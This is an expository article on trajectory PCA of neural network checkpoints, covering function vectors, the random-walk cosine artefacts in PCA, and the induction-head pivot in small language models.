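# Trajectory PCA of Neural Network Functions Across Training Checkpoints

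## Checkpoints, functions as vectors, and principal components

Trajectory PCA is a method for studying how a neural network changes during training. A researcher saves copies of the network at many points in training, runs every copy on the same fixed inputs, and writes each copy's outputs as one list of numbers. Each list is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and the series of lists traces a path. Principal component analysis (PCA), a standard statistical technique for replacing many correlated measurements with a few, then reduces the path to two or three curves.

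Training is usually recorded as a single curve of average error, which hides how the model's outputs on individual inputs change. ICLR Blogposts' *How to visualize training dynamics in neural networks* gives the example of a bump in the curve, which might come from a batch of gibberish data or from the model acquiring a basic new ability. Researchers can't tell which from the curve alone. Trajectory PCA starts from the separate outputs on every input, so researchers don't have to decide in advance which outputs matter. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, trace the method to a 1993 study of proteins. Neuroscientists adopted it later, followed by machine-learning researchers. A known hazard is that purely random motion also produces smooth curves with suggestive turns, as Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018)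 proved for random walks in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*.

### Weights, training and checkpoints

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. The transformers that Carroll and colleagues studied have 2.65 million. Training starts from random weights and changes them slightly at each step to lower the loss, which measures how wrong the network's outputs are on a batch of examples. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one training step. Carroll and colleagues trained each network for 150,000 steps and kept 2,203 checkpoints, some at regular intervals and the rest concentrated near the start, when a network changes fastest.

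A transformer is the type of neural network used in today's language models. It takes a sequence of tokens, which for text are words or pieces of words, and computes an output at every position from the tokens up to that position. In a language model, this output is a set of logits, one raw score for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities for the next token.

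In-context learning is the ability of a trained model to improve at a new task using material in its input, with no change to its weights. *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) defines a model as learning in context if its loss falls consistently from earlier positions in a sequence to later ones. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues and Carroll and colleagues both trained small transformers on an artificial version of the problem called in-context linear regression. Each sequence consists of pairs (x, y), where y is a noisy linear function of x. The model has to predict each y from its x and the pairs before it, so it does better if it can work out the coefficients from those pairs. Researchers can derive the best possible predictions for this task from theory, which gives them an exact standard to compare a network with.

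### How a function becomes a vector

PCA operates on points, and a network's function is not obviously a point. Written out in full it would be an infinite table with a row for every possible input. The way round this is to settle for a finite piece of the table. Fix an evaluation set of n inputs, and suppose that the network returns m numbers for each. Run a checkpoint on all n inputs and join the results end to end. With w for the weights at training step t, and f for the network's function, the result is

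a(t) = ( f(x₁, w), f(x₂, w), …, f(xₙ, w) ),

a vector of length mn. This is the function vector of the checkpoint. If a network gives (0.1, 0.9) on the first input and (0.4, 0.6) on the second, its function vector is (0.1, 0.9, 0.4, 0.6). The order of the entries is a matter of indifference so long as it stays the same for every checkpoint, because the third entry must always mean the first output on the second input.

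Images are routinely turned into vectors in the same way. Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026), in *Mathematics of Data Science*, use the example of handwritten digits, where each picture of 28 by 28 pixels becomes a vector of 784 brightness values and PCA treats 60,000 pictures as 60,000 points. Carroll and colleagues used 512 input sequences with 16 predictions in each, so a function vector has 8,192 entries. Language models can have much longer function vectors. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the logits at just 1,000 positions come to 50 million numbers.

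The squared distance between two checkpoints' function vectors is the sum of the squared differences between their outputs, taken over every output and every input in the evaluation set. If it is zero, the checkpoints agree on the whole evaluation set. They may still disagree on other inputs, so the choice of inputs limits what the method can detect.

### Why track outputs and not weights

A checkpoint is already a list of numbers, so one can apply PCA directly to its weights, without an evaluation set. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein examined this practice. The objection to it is that weights are a redundant description of what a network does.

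A network with one hidden neuron and two weights, w and v, multiplies its input x by w, replaces the result with zero if it is negative (the ReLU operation), and then multiplies by v. With w = 1 and v = 2, the output is 2x for positive x and zero otherwise. Setting w = 2 and v = 1 gives the same output. The two settings are about 1.4 apart in weight space, but the distance between their functions is zero.

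Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025) catalogue many such transformations in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with all their connections, leaves the function unchanged. So does multiplying the query weights in a transformer's attention layers, which compare "queries" with "keys", by any invertible matrix and cancelling the effect in the key weights. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) counts d! relabellings (d × (d − 1) × … × 1) and d free scaling factors for a ReLU layer of d neurons. The scaling requires the ReLU or something like it, but relabelling works for any activation function. For a layer of 512 neurons, the size in Carroll and colleagues' transformers, the number of relabellings has 1,167 digits.

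This matters most when comparing training runs. Two networks that start from different random weights can learn the same function and still be far apart in weight space. Networks of different sizes have weight vectors of different lengths, so their weights can't be put in one table, but their predictions on a shared evaluation set can. *The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold* (2023) uses this to show networks of different architectures in one plot. The case against using weights is weaker within a single run, because successive checkpoints differ by small steps and neurons do not suddenly swap positions. But the weights can still drift in directions that don't affect the outputs, and PCA of the weights includes that drift in the variation it measures.

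Function vectors leave out the mechanism, so trajectory PCA cannot detect a network reorganising internally if its outputs on the evaluation set stay the same. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (Theiss, Saxe and colleagues, 2026) compares the patterns of similarity in the internal activity of tiny networks trained on XOR, the task of reporting whether exactly one of two inputs is on. When the networks had spare neurons, those that computed exactly the same function could have nearly uncorrelated internal patterns, and those that computed different functions could have highly correlated ones.

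### From trajectory matrix to curves

Suppose there are T checkpoints, each with a function vector of length p = mn. The computation has four steps.

1. Stack the function vectors as rows, in order of training, to form the trajectory matrix, with T rows and p columns. For one of Carroll and colleagues' runs it is 2,203 by 8,192. (Hoogland and colleagues write checkpoints as columns, which is the same table turned on its side.)
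2. Average the rows to get the mean row, and subtract it from every row. Call the result X.
3. Compute the singular value decomposition of X, which is a factorisation X = UΛVᵀ. The columns of V are perpendicular directions of length one in the space of function vectors. Λ is zero except for the singular values on its diagonal, in decreasing order.
4. Multiply X by the first few columns of V. Each checkpoint now has one coordinate per column, and a plot of these coordinates shows the trajectory.

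The first column of V is the direction along which the checkpoints spread out most. Each later column is the direction of greatest spread at right angles to all the earlier ones. Bandeira and colleagues derive the same directions by finding the line, plane or higher-dimensional flat sheet with the smallest total squared distance to the points. The best sheet passes through the mean of the points, which is why step 2 comes before step 3.

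Because PCA subtracts the mean, a coordinate of zero marks the average of all the checkpoints, not the untrained network, and the network may never have computed that average function at any step. Subtracting the mean also cancels any fixed vector added to every row. *An Analytical Characterization of Sloppiness in Neural Networks* (2025) applies PCA to residuals, meaning predictions minus correct answers. Since the correct answers are the same at every checkpoint, the components are the same as those of the predictions.

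The directions are also the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix, the p by p table of how each pair of outputs varies together. The decomposition in step 3 avoids building that table, which has 67 million entries for 8,192 outputs. It is also more accurate, because the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix are proportional to the squares of the singular values. A ratio of 10⁸ between two singular values becomes 10¹⁶ between eigenvalues, and the smaller eigenvalue is lost to rounding error.

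Most work on neural networks uses "principal component" for a direction, a column of V, but Jolliffe and Cadima (2016), in *Principal component analysis*, reserve the term for the column of coordinates along that direction and find the other usage confusing. In their terminology, the coordinate of one checkpoint along a component is its score, and the entries of the direction are the loadings. There is one loading for each output on each input, and it gives that output's weight in the component.

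Their example of 88 fossil teeth, with nine measurements each, shows how scores and loadings work together. In the first component, all nine loadings have the same sign, so a tooth's score is a rough measure of its overall size. In the second, the three length measurements have loadings of one sign and the six height and width measurements have the other, so the score reflects shape, separating long, low teeth from short, tall ones. Only the contrast between positive and negative carries information, because which side is positive is arbitrary. Multiplying a component by −1 gives an equally good solution, so a curve that goes up in one researcher's plot may go down in another's plot of the same data.

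A component's explained variance is the share of the total variation among checkpoints that it accounts for. It equals the component's squared singular value divided by the sum of all the squared singular values. For the teeth, the first two shares are 78.8% and 16.7%, so a two-dimensional plot keeps 95.5% of the variation. The first two components explain less for neural networks. Hoogland and colleagues report 56%, 15% and 7% for the first three components of a small language model, and 65%, 8% and 5% for a regression transformer. When Carroll and colleagues analysed all their runs together, two components explained only 27.5%. Jolliffe and Cadima describe 70% as a common but subjective cut-off for how much variation to retain.

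A large share of variance in the first component doesn't prove there is structure either. Bandeira and colleagues draw 1,000 random points in 500 dimensions from a distribution whose true variance is 1 in every direction, but the variances that PCA returns range from about 0.09 to about 2.9. Some directions would seem to matter thirty times as much as others if judged by these variances alone.

The computation does not use the order of the checkpoints, so shuffling the rows of the trajectory matrix gives the same components with the same shares of variance. The order matters only afterwards, when someone connects the scores in sequence. If a component's score rises steadily through training, that is a finding about the data, because nothing in the four steps forces it to.

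### Two skills at three checkpoints

The ICLR tutorial describes a hypothetical model that learns one half of its data first and then the other half, and suggests that PCA would probably give two large components. In a smaller version that can be worked out by hand, a network has two skills, each scored from 0 (absent) to 1 (complete), and its function vector is the pair of scores. The network has neither skill at the first checkpoint, only the first skill at the second checkpoint, and both skills at the third. The trajectory matrix therefore has the rows (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1).

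The mean row is (2/3, 1/3). Subtracting it leaves (−2/3, −1/3), (1/3, −1/3) and (1/3, 2/3). The squares in each column add up to 2/3, and the products of the two columns add up to 2/9 − 1/9 + 2/9 = 1/3, so the matrix XᵀX has 2/3 on the diagonal and 1/3 off it. A symmetric matrix of that form has eigenvectors along (1, 1) and (1, −1), here with eigenvalues 2/3 + 1/3 = 1 and 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3. These are the squared singular values. Their sum is 4/3, so the first component explains 75% of the variance and the second 25%.

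To get the scores, we first scale each direction to length one, which turns (1, 1) into (0.71, 0.71) and (1, −1) into (0.71, −0.71). We then multiply each centred row by each scaled direction, entry by entry, and add the products.

| Checkpoint | First skill | Second skill | First score | Second score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.71 | −0.24 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.71 | −0.24 |

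Two components are enough to describe two skills, so no information is lost. For example, adding 0.47 times (0.71, −0.71) to the mean (2/3, 1/3) gives back the second checkpoint, (1, 0). Without the subtraction in step 2, the first direction would have been (0.85, 0.53), tilted towards the skill that was present for longer, because the method would have measured spread from the origin instead of the mean.

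The first score orders the checkpoints in time. Its two loadings are equal, so it is the sum of the two skills, apart from a shift and a change of scale, and here that sum increases from each checkpoint to the next.

The second score rises until the second checkpoint and then falls, although neither skill ever declines. Its loadings are 0.71 on the first skill and −0.71 on the second, so the score measures how far the first skill is ahead of the second. That lead opens when the network acquires the first skill and closes when the second catches up. A reader who saw only this curve could easily conclude, wrongly, that the network had learned something and then lost it.

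A network that really does forget a skill can produce the same curve as the second score in the table, apart from scale. One such network has neither skill at the first checkpoint, gains the first skill by the second, and loses it by the third, so its checkpoints are (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 0). All the variation lies along the first skill, so one component explains 100% of it, with scores of −0.33, 0.67 and −0.33. The shape of the turn therefore cannot distinguish a skill that vanished from a skill that another one caught up with. The loadings can, and they are quick to read when there are only two entries, but Carroll and colleagues' components have 8,192 entries.

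## PCA of weight trajectories and random walks, 1993 to 2018

### From proteins to network weights

Trajectory PCA began as a way to analyse simulated proteins. A molecular dynamics simulation computes the position of every atom at thousands of successive moments. In *Normal Modes and Essential Dynamics*, Hayward and de Groot describe such simulations as notoriously hard to analyse. In 1993 Amadei, Linssen and Berendsen treated the coordinates at each moment as one long vector, applied PCA to the series, and named the method essential dynamics. The first few components often describe motions of the whole molecule, according to *Covariance analysis*, a page in the manual for the simulation program GROMACS. A protein that tumbles changes all its coordinates without changing its shape, a complication that resembles the redundancy of network weights. The manual's remedy is to align every snapshot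 with a reference structure before the analysis.

In 2005, Briggman, Abarbanel and Kristan used PCA to follow the joint activity of many leech neurons while the nervous system chose between swimming and crawling.

Lorch (2016), in *Visualizing Deep Network Training Trajectories with PCA*, applied the same computation to the weights of small image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 (colour photographs) and MNIST (handwritten digits). Lorch saved the weights every five steps, which for CIFAR-10 gave 1,000 snapshots of 145,578 weights. In every run that trained successfully, the first score rose throughout training, while the second rose and then fell, usually peaking near the halfway point. This pattern held on both datasets and with different optimisation algorithms. Lorch did not know what the two components represented. Some of the higher components traced circles or Lissajous curves when plotted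 against each other. Lorch interpreted these as real oscillations and suggested a link to a theory in which gradient descent with momentum behaves like a system of coupled springs.

Hao Li and colleagues applied PCA to weight trajectories in 2018 and noted that the first two components captured most of the variance. In the same year, Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein showed that this is also true of high-dimensional random walks, which involve no learning.

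### Scores as eigenvectors of inner products

Their proof uses a second way of computing the scores. In the decomposition X = UΛVᵀ, the scores are XV, which equals UΛ. The columns of U are eigenvectors of XXᵀ, a matrix with one row and one column for each checkpoint. Its entry for checkpoints s and t is the inner product of their centred vectors. The scores on each component over time are therefore an eigenvector of this matrix multiplied by a singular value.

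The curves therefore depend only on the inner products between checkpoints. Two trajectories with the same inner products have the same curves, even if one consists of atomic coordinates and the other of a network's predictions. This means we can work out what PCA does to a random walk from the walk's inner products alone.

### The variance formula

A random walk adds a random vector at each step, independent of all the earlier ones. The steps average to zero, so the walk has no preferred direction. Suppose the average squared length of a step is 1 and there are many more dimensions than steps. Independent random vectors in a high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular and almost equal in length. In 10,000 dimensions, for example, two steps of length 1 typically have an inner product of about 0.01 in size. The derivation below treats the steps as exactly perpendicular and of length 1.

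1. Let the rows of X be the T centred checkpoints. Centring cancels the starting point, so only the T − 1 steps between checkpoints matter. If D is the matrix that subtracts each row from the next, then DX = R, where the rows of R are the steps. RRᵀ is the identity matrix, because the steps are perpendicular and have length 1.
2. Every column of X sums to zero, so the steps determine X completely. This makes XXᵀ the inverse of L = DᵀD for all series that sum to zero. The two matrices have the same eigenvectors there, and their eigenvalues are reciprocals.
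3. L replaces each entry u(t) of a series with 2u(t) − u(t − 1) − u(t + 1). The first and last entries have only one neighbour, and L uses the entry itself in place of the missing one.
4. Now try u(t) = cos(πk(t − ½)/T). The two neighbours of any entry add up to 2cos(πk/T) times that entry, and the offset of one half makes the rule work at both ends as well. So u is an eigenvector of L with eigenvalue 2 − 2cos(πk/T), for k = 1, 2, …, T − 1.
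5. Taking the reciprocal gives the variation along component k, which is λₖ = 1/(2 − 2cos(πk/T)).
6. By Pythagoras, the squared distance between checkpoints s and t is the number of steps between them. Adding this up over all pairs and dividing by T gives the total variation around the mean, (T² − 1)/6.
7. For a long walk, 2 − 2cos(πk/T) is close to π²k²/T², so λₖ is close to T²/(π²k²). Dividing by the total leaves an explained variance of 6/(π²k²).

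The first component of a random walk thus explains 61% of the variance, the second 15% and the third 7%. The first 12 together explain about 95%, even when the walk has many thousands of dimensions. The first three shares are close to those of Hoogland and colleagues' small language model.

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein reach the same formula less directly. They approximate the matrix by a circulant one, in which each row is the previous row shifted by one place. The eigenvectors of a circulant matrix are waves. They divide by T(T + 1)/2, the total for a walk that has not had its mean subtracted, which is about three times too large and would put the first share at 20%. Rescaling the shares to add up to 1 fixes this. *PCA of High Dimensional Trajectory* (2022) gives the correct total, but its last formula has T + 1 inside the cosine where it should have T. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein were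 correcting an earlier derivation by Moore and Ahmed (2017), who had seen the same effect in the evolution of influenza viruses.

In a simulated walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions, the measured shares closely matched the formula. The proof requires the random steps to spread over many more dimensions than there are steps, but they don't have to come from a normal distribution or be equally large in all directions.

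### Lissajous curves

The score on component k is proportional to cos(πkt/T)/k, apart from the small offset. Each component therefore has a fixed shape, with turning points at equal intervals.

| Component | Explained variance | Turning points, as fractions of the walk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61% | none |
| 2 | 15% | 1/2 |
| 3 | 7% | 1/3, 2/3 |
| 4 | 4% | 1/4, 1/2, 3/4 |

A plot of any two components is a Lissajous curve. Plotted against the first score, the second forms a parabola, because cos 2θ = 2cos²θ − 1, and the third forms an S-shaped cubic. These curves match the regularities Lorch found, in which the first score moves in one direction throughout, the second reverses halfway, and higher components look like oscillations. A random walk produces these shapes without any restoring force, so the shapes alone are not evidence that the weights oscillate.

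The forum post *the purposeful drunkard* shows the curves emerging as the number of dimensions grows. A five-dimensional walk looks erratic when plotted on its first two components. With 250 points in 25 dimensions, an orderly shape begins to appear, and in 500 dimensions the walk crosses the plot smoothly with a single turn. The post's author had once plotted the output of a random sampler the same way, seen similar curves, and concluded that the sampler had a hidden bias.

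A commenter on the post proposes a permutation test that shuffles the data to destroy its correlations, repeats the PCA many times, and checks whether the real components explain more variance than the shuffled ones. This tests against the wrong alternative, because a pure random walk would pass easily. Shuffling each column separately destroys the order in time, and with it the accumulation of steps that gives a random walk its dominant first component.

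The derivation assumes only that the steps are perpendicular and equally long, not that they are random. The imaginary network that acquired two skills over three checkpoints made two such steps, and setting T = 3 in the formulas reproduces its explained variances and, up to sign, all six of its scores. A network that learned a hundred separate skills of equal size, one after another, would likewise have exactly the curves of a random walk. Cosines therefore show that the inner products between checkpoints contain no more information than a count of the steps between them, but they can't show that training was aimless.

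### Drift, momentum and a pull towards a centre

Training differs from a plain random walk because the gradient gives it a direction, optimisers carry over part of their previous movement, and the loss pulls the weights back if they stray too far. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein consider each of these differences.

When a long random walk has a constant drift, its first component points along the drift, and the others behave much as they do without it. Even a weak drift has a large effect, because it accumulates in proportion to the number of steps, while random movement grows only with the square root. If each step includes a constant push one tenth as long as its random part, the first component explains about 93% of the variance after 1,000 steps. The second score still turns at the halfway point. It follows a full cosine, which is symmetric about the middle, and drift adds a straight line,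 which is antisymmetric, so the drift doesn't affect it. A dominant first component is therefore evidence of consistent movement, but it doesn't make the turn in the second component meaningful.

Momentum makes each move equal to a fraction γ of the previous move plus a new random step. The scores of a long walk are still cosines. Rearranging Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein's formula shows that momentum multiplies the variance along component k by 1/(1 + γ² − 2γcos(πk/T)). For the first few components, this factor is close to 1/(1 − γ)² and hardly depends on k, so their shares of the variance barely change. In short runs, momentum shifts some variance from the later components to the earlier ones. The approximation fails when momentum lasts about as long as the run, as in their test with γ = 0.999 and 1,000 steps.

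A pull towards a centre turns the walk into an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck process. Before each random step, the walk's distance from the centre shrinks by a fraction α. A walk that starts at the centre first moves outwards like a free random walk, since the pull is weak there. The pull balances the random steps at a distance of 1/√(α(2 − α)) step lengths. For α = 0.01 this is about 7.1 step lengths, which the walk reaches after about 50 steps. It then wanders over a sphere of that radius, and in a high-dimensional space it practically never returns to the centre.

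The PCA of a random walk with a pull toward the centre depends on how many steps the walk runs. In simulations of 1,000 steps, a pull of α = 0.0001 gave almost the same PCA plots as a free walk. At α = 0.001 the Lissajous curves began to deviate visibly, and at α = 0.1 they were unrecognisable. At that strength, the walk had crossed its sphere many times, and the first components had nearly equal variances. In a real network, the loss curves steeply in some directions and gently in others. The gentle directions come to dominate the PCA, because the walk keeps spreading along them after it has reached its limit in the steep ones. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein conclude that the trajectory in a general bowl will look much like a free random walk.

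### A linear model and ResNet-50-v2

They then compared these processes with two real training runs. In the first, a linear model trained on CIFAR-10 for 10,000 steps reached 29.1% accuracy. In the second, ResNet-50-v2, an image classifier with about 25 million weights, reached 71.46% accuracy after 150,000 steps of training on ImageNet. PCA on 25 million weights was impractical, so they used a random matrix to reduce each checkpoint to 30,000 numbers. Such a projection nearly preserves inner products, and the scores depend only on those. For ResNet, they analysed the first, middle and last 1,500 steps separately, and also every hundredth step of the whole run.

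The linear model moved more consistently than a random walk at the start. By the middle of training, its variances had flattened, except for the first, and resembled those of an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck process. This makes sense for a model that has largely converged and is fluctuating around its solution.

ResNet's variances resembled those of a random walk with a strong drift. The first component explained more variance than the formula predicts, especially near the end of training, and the other components followed the formula well. ResNet's mid-training curves looked almost identical to a random walk's, except that the ends of the parabola bent slightly outwards. Surprisingly, the larger and more capable network's curves looked more like a random walk's, though the resemblance weakened later in training for both models.

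Over the whole run, both models looked more like a random walk with exponentially shrinking steps. To check this on a synthetic regression problem, Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein measured how fast the training steps shrank and simulated a random walk with the same rate of decay. The plots were very similar. Shrinking steps also make the second score turn before the halfway checkpoint, so a turn somewhere other than the middle doesn't rule out a random walk.

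The comparison covers only the weights of two image models, not their outputs. The theorem holds for any high-dimensional random walk, including one in the space of function vectors, but it does not show that function vectors move like a random walk. Researchers took up that empirical question in 2024.

### Cosine content

Protein researchers had already encountered the same problem in 2000, when Berk Hess showed that the principal components of high-dimensional random diffusion are almost perfect cosines. The first few components of motion in simulations of large proteins often looked like cosines too, and he concluded that many simulations were too short to reveal the proteins' collective motions. The GROMACS manual now warns that users may be looking at noise if the first component resembles half a cosine wave and the second a full one.

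Hess's measure of the resemblance is the cosine content. For a score pₖ(t) recorded over a total time T, it is

cₖ = (2/T) · ( ∫₀ᵀ cos(πkt/T) pₖ(t) dt )² / ∫₀ᵀ pₖ(t)² dt.

The first integral measures how closely the score matches the cosine expected for component k, and dividing by the second removes the effect of the score's overall size. The result is 1 for a perfect cosine and 0 for a curve orthogonal to it.

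A high cosine content for the first component is less informative than it sounds, because most one-way changes roughly resemble half a cosine wave, which moves smoothly from one level to another. A score that rises in a straight line, as it would under pure drift, has a cosine content of 96/π⁴, or about 0.99. A score that stays flat except for a single jump at the halfway point still reaches 8/π², or about 0.81.

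This causes little trouble with proteins, because a simulation that has run long enough should move back and forth among the protein's possible shapes instead of passing through them once. A high cosine content therefore indicates that the simulation hasn't run long enough. Guidance from the Max Planck Institute for Biophysical Chemistry gives this interpretation and adds that the direction of the component may still be meaningful. Palese (2015), in *Random Matrix Theory in molecular dynamics analysis*, deliberately produced high cosine content in simulations of a small copper-carrying protein, but found that the motion was not really random diffusion.

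Training is different because a network that learns successfully should not return to its untrained state. A high cosine content in the first component is therefore unsurprising, whether or not the network developed in stages. The manual's other check is no better suited to training. It compares the components from the first and second halves of a simulation, which should agree if the protein has explored all its shapes. In a training run, the components may differ because the network learned different things in each half.

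### Smooth time series in general

Maxwell Shinn's *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis* (2023) extended the warning to data that don't come from a random walk, as Dyer and Kording explain in their commentary, *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (2023). PCA also produces oscillating components from signals that change smoothly, and from signals with similar shapes that occur at different times, even if the data contain no oscillation.

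This happens because nearby moments in a smoothly changing signal have similar values and distant ones do not, so the inner product of two moments depends mostly on how far apart they are. A matrix of such inner products has eigenvectors close to sine and cosine waves. Dyer and Kording point out that PCA also yields wave patterns for natural images, where neighbouring pixels tend to be alike.

A network in training could plausibly meet both of Shinn's conditions. Its outputs change little between neighbouring checkpoints, and if it learns many things along similar curves at different times, the result is a set of shifted signals. Showing that training is not a random walk therefore doesn't establish that the turns are meaningful, since a smooth, directed process can produce the same turns.

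Dyer and Kording suggest alternatives to PCA, including methods that don't require components to be perpendicular. They warn that more flexible methods can also find structure that isn't there. One such method, which looks for rotations in neural activity, has found rotations in data that had none.

### The direction of weight trajectories

Research on weights has since measured direction without PCA. In *The Directionality of Optimization Trajectories in Neural Networks*, Singh, He and colleagues (2025) compared every pair of checkpoints by cosine similarity, the inner product of two weight vectors after scaling both to length one. They measured the vectors from zero, not from the mean checkpoint. For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet with standard settings, the average similarity was 0.764. It rose to 0.979 when they switched off momentum and weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights.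 For three Pythia language models of increasing size, the averages were 0.678, 0.759 and 0.815.

Singh and colleagues treat these values as evidence of a highly structured path, since random points in 25 million dimensions would have similarities near zero. A random walk is a stricter comparison. In a long walk that starts from zero, checkpoints s and t, with s the earlier, have a similarity of √(s/t), and the average over all pairs is 2/3. The average is higher for a walk that starts from non-zero weights, as networks do, because every checkpoint shares the starting point. In a footnote, Singh and colleagues report that real trajectories are still more aligned than a random walk. But their theoretical argument for very wide networks suggests that much of the similarity comes from the initial weights, because the trained weights stay aligned with them even when the network learns new features.

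The angles that Singh and colleagues measured between successive updates, taken over whole epochs (passes through the training data), are more informative. In a random walk these angles are close to 90 degrees, and a steady drift makes them smaller. For ResNet-50 they were larger than 90 degrees through most of training, except for short periods after a cut in the learning rate, so each update partly undid the one before. Singh and colleagues attribute this to the weights bouncing back and forth in the directions where the loss curves most sharply. The angles in an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck process are slightly larger than 90 degrees for a related reason, since the pull towards the centre reverses part of each step.

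The steps of a real network are therefore not independent, although the random-walk proof assumes they are. This has little effect on the first few components, which capture movement that accumulates over many epochs, while rapid bouncing mostly appears in later components. A weight trajectory can therefore still produce a parabola even if every step violates the proof's assumptions.

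## Mapping what networks predict during training, 2010 to 2024

### Output vectors of digit classifiers

Researchers plotted network outputs during training six years before Lorch plotted weights. In *Why Does Unsupervised Pre-training Help Deep Learning?*, Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2010) studied a two-phase training procedure. In the first phase, unsupervised pre-training, each layer learns to represent the main variations among the inputs without labels. The second phase is ordinary training with labels. They wanted to know whether pre-trained networks end up somewhere different from networks that start with random weights. Since different weights can give the same function, they compared outputs rather than weights. They ran each partly trained network on the MNIST test images and joined its outputs into one vector, which is a function vector, although they didn't use that term.

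They collected these vectors from 50 networks with pre-training and 50 without, then reduced them all together to two dimensions using two non-linear methods. t-SNE is designed to keep close neighbours close, and Isomap to preserve the larger layout. On the t-SNE map, networks of the same type stayed together for about seven epochs, then spread apart and never came close again. On the Isomap map, the pre-trained networks occupied a separate and much smaller region. The pre-trained networks grew more alike during training, while the others grew less alike.

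Erhan and colleagues took the fanning out as a sign that each run settles into a different local minimum, where small changes to the weights no longer lower the loss. They also noted that the test error hardly improves after the seventh epoch, so the runs may separate when they begin to overfit. The maps show how runs differ but don't divide a single run into stages. A t-SNE map also distorts long distances, and its axes have no loadings, so a reader cannot trace a turn in a trajectory back to particular images.

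In a shorter paper with the same title, Erhan, Courville and colleagues (2010) used output vectors but did not map them. They trained networks on ten million examples, resampled one million of them at a time, and measured how much the final outputs on a fixed test set varied. The earliest examples affected the outputs most, which is consistent with runs diverging early. *Practical recommendations for gradient-based training of deep architectures* (2012) suggested plotting trajectories in function space to monitor training, again with t-SNE or Isomap.

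### Token losses of language models

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, applied the idea to transformers and used PCA instead. They saved checkpoints far more often for one of their two main groups of language models than for the other.

| | Small models | Large models |
|---|---|---|
| Number of models | 12 | 6 |
| Layers | 1 to 6 | 4 to 40 |
| Weights, excluding embeddings | not listed | 13 million to 13 billion |
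| Checkpoints per model | 200 | 14 or 15 |
| Spacing | every 50 steps | at each doubling of the step count |

They took 10,000 passages of 512 tokens and picked one random position in each, keeping the same positions for every checkpoint. At each position they recorded the loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. This gave a vector of 10,000 losses for each checkpoint.

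A function vector of logits at the same positions would have 655 million entries. The loss vector is much smaller but omits information, because the loss depends only on the probability of the correct token. Two checkpoints that give the correct tokens the same probabilities have the same loss vector, even if they spread the remaining probability over quite different wrong tokens. Researchers have nevertheless returned to loss vectors since 2025, for instance in *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025).

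Olsson and colleagues stacked the loss vectors of all the models in a group into one matrix and applied PCA once, so every model's path appears on the same two axes. Carroll and colleagues later called this joint trajectory PCA. The matrix for the small models had 2,400 rows.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" (2022) compared the models' paths on the PCA plot with a score for in-context learning: the average loss at the 500th token of a passage minus the average loss at the 50th. Early in training, the loss at the 500th token was less than 0.15 nats (units of loss based on the natural logarithm) lower than at the 50th. The gap then widened abruptly to about 0.4 nats and stayed there. In the small models, this happened between roughly 1 and 3 billion tokens of training. Every model with more than one layer showed the same jump, and its path pivoted in the same window.

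Olsson and colleagues chose the window from the rate of change of the in-context learning score rather than fitting it to the pivot. But the two measurements overlap because about nine tenths of the randomly chosen positions come after the 50th token, so a sudden improvement late in the passages will necessarily move the loss vector. The plot also shows the direction of that movement.

### Why the paths pivot

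If a model kept improving the same predictions in the same proportions, its path through the space of losses would be a straight line. The path bends when the pattern of improvement changes.

Early in training, a model can easily lower its loss by learning which tokens tend to follow which. In the window, it acquires induction heads. Attention heads are the units in an attention layer that move information between positions. An induction head continues repeated text by finding an earlier occurrence of the current token and raising the probability of the token that followed it.

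Olsson and colleagues illustrated the effect with the first paragraph of a Harry Potter novel. After the window, a model was much better at completing "Dursleys", a name that the passage repeats. It was worse at predicting "Potter" in the first appearance of "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before. Some losses therefore rise while others fall, unlike the general improvement that came earlier.

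A one-layer model cannot form induction heads. To find the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, a head needs information about what preceded each token. An ordinary head compares only the tokens themselves, so a head in an earlier layer must first copy that information across. A one-layer model has no earlier layer, so it gains little in-context learning and its training trajectory shows no pivot.

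The one-layer models, which are the exception, are a useful control because PCA can make the path of almost any smooth process look curved. They were analyzed in the same way and plotted on the same axes, but their paths showed no pivot. However, they supplied only two of the twelve sets of rows, so the other models largely determined the axes, and a one-layer model's path could still turn in a direction that the plot leaves out.

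Two experiments that do not use PCA provide stronger evidence. In the first, Olsson and colleagues altered the attention heads so that each could combine information about a token with information about the previous token, which let a single layer form an induction head. The altered one-layer model went through the abrupt change, and the altered two-layer model went through it earlier than the unaltered one. All these models saw the same data in the same order, so an unusual batch of text cannot explain the shift.

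In the second experiment, the researchers subtracted a model's loss vector at the start of the window from its loss vector at the end. They then removed attention heads from the small models one at a time and measured how far each removal moved the losses along the direction of this difference. Removing induction heads moved the losses backwards, as if undoing part of the change.

The evidence is weaker for the large models. The four smallest of them have checkpoints at about 2.1, 4.3 and 8.6 billion tokens. Only one of these falls in the overall window, which Olsson and colleagues put at 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. Joining three points with straight lines can produce a sharp corner even if the model changed smoothly, and they caution that a coincidence is less surprising with only 15 checkpoints. The small models have about 40 checkpoints in their window, but the learning rate was still rising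 during the first part, and research in 2024 found that the sharp pivot is a smooth bend. The pivot is good evidence that the models began to improve at something different, but it doesn't establish a boundary between two stages.

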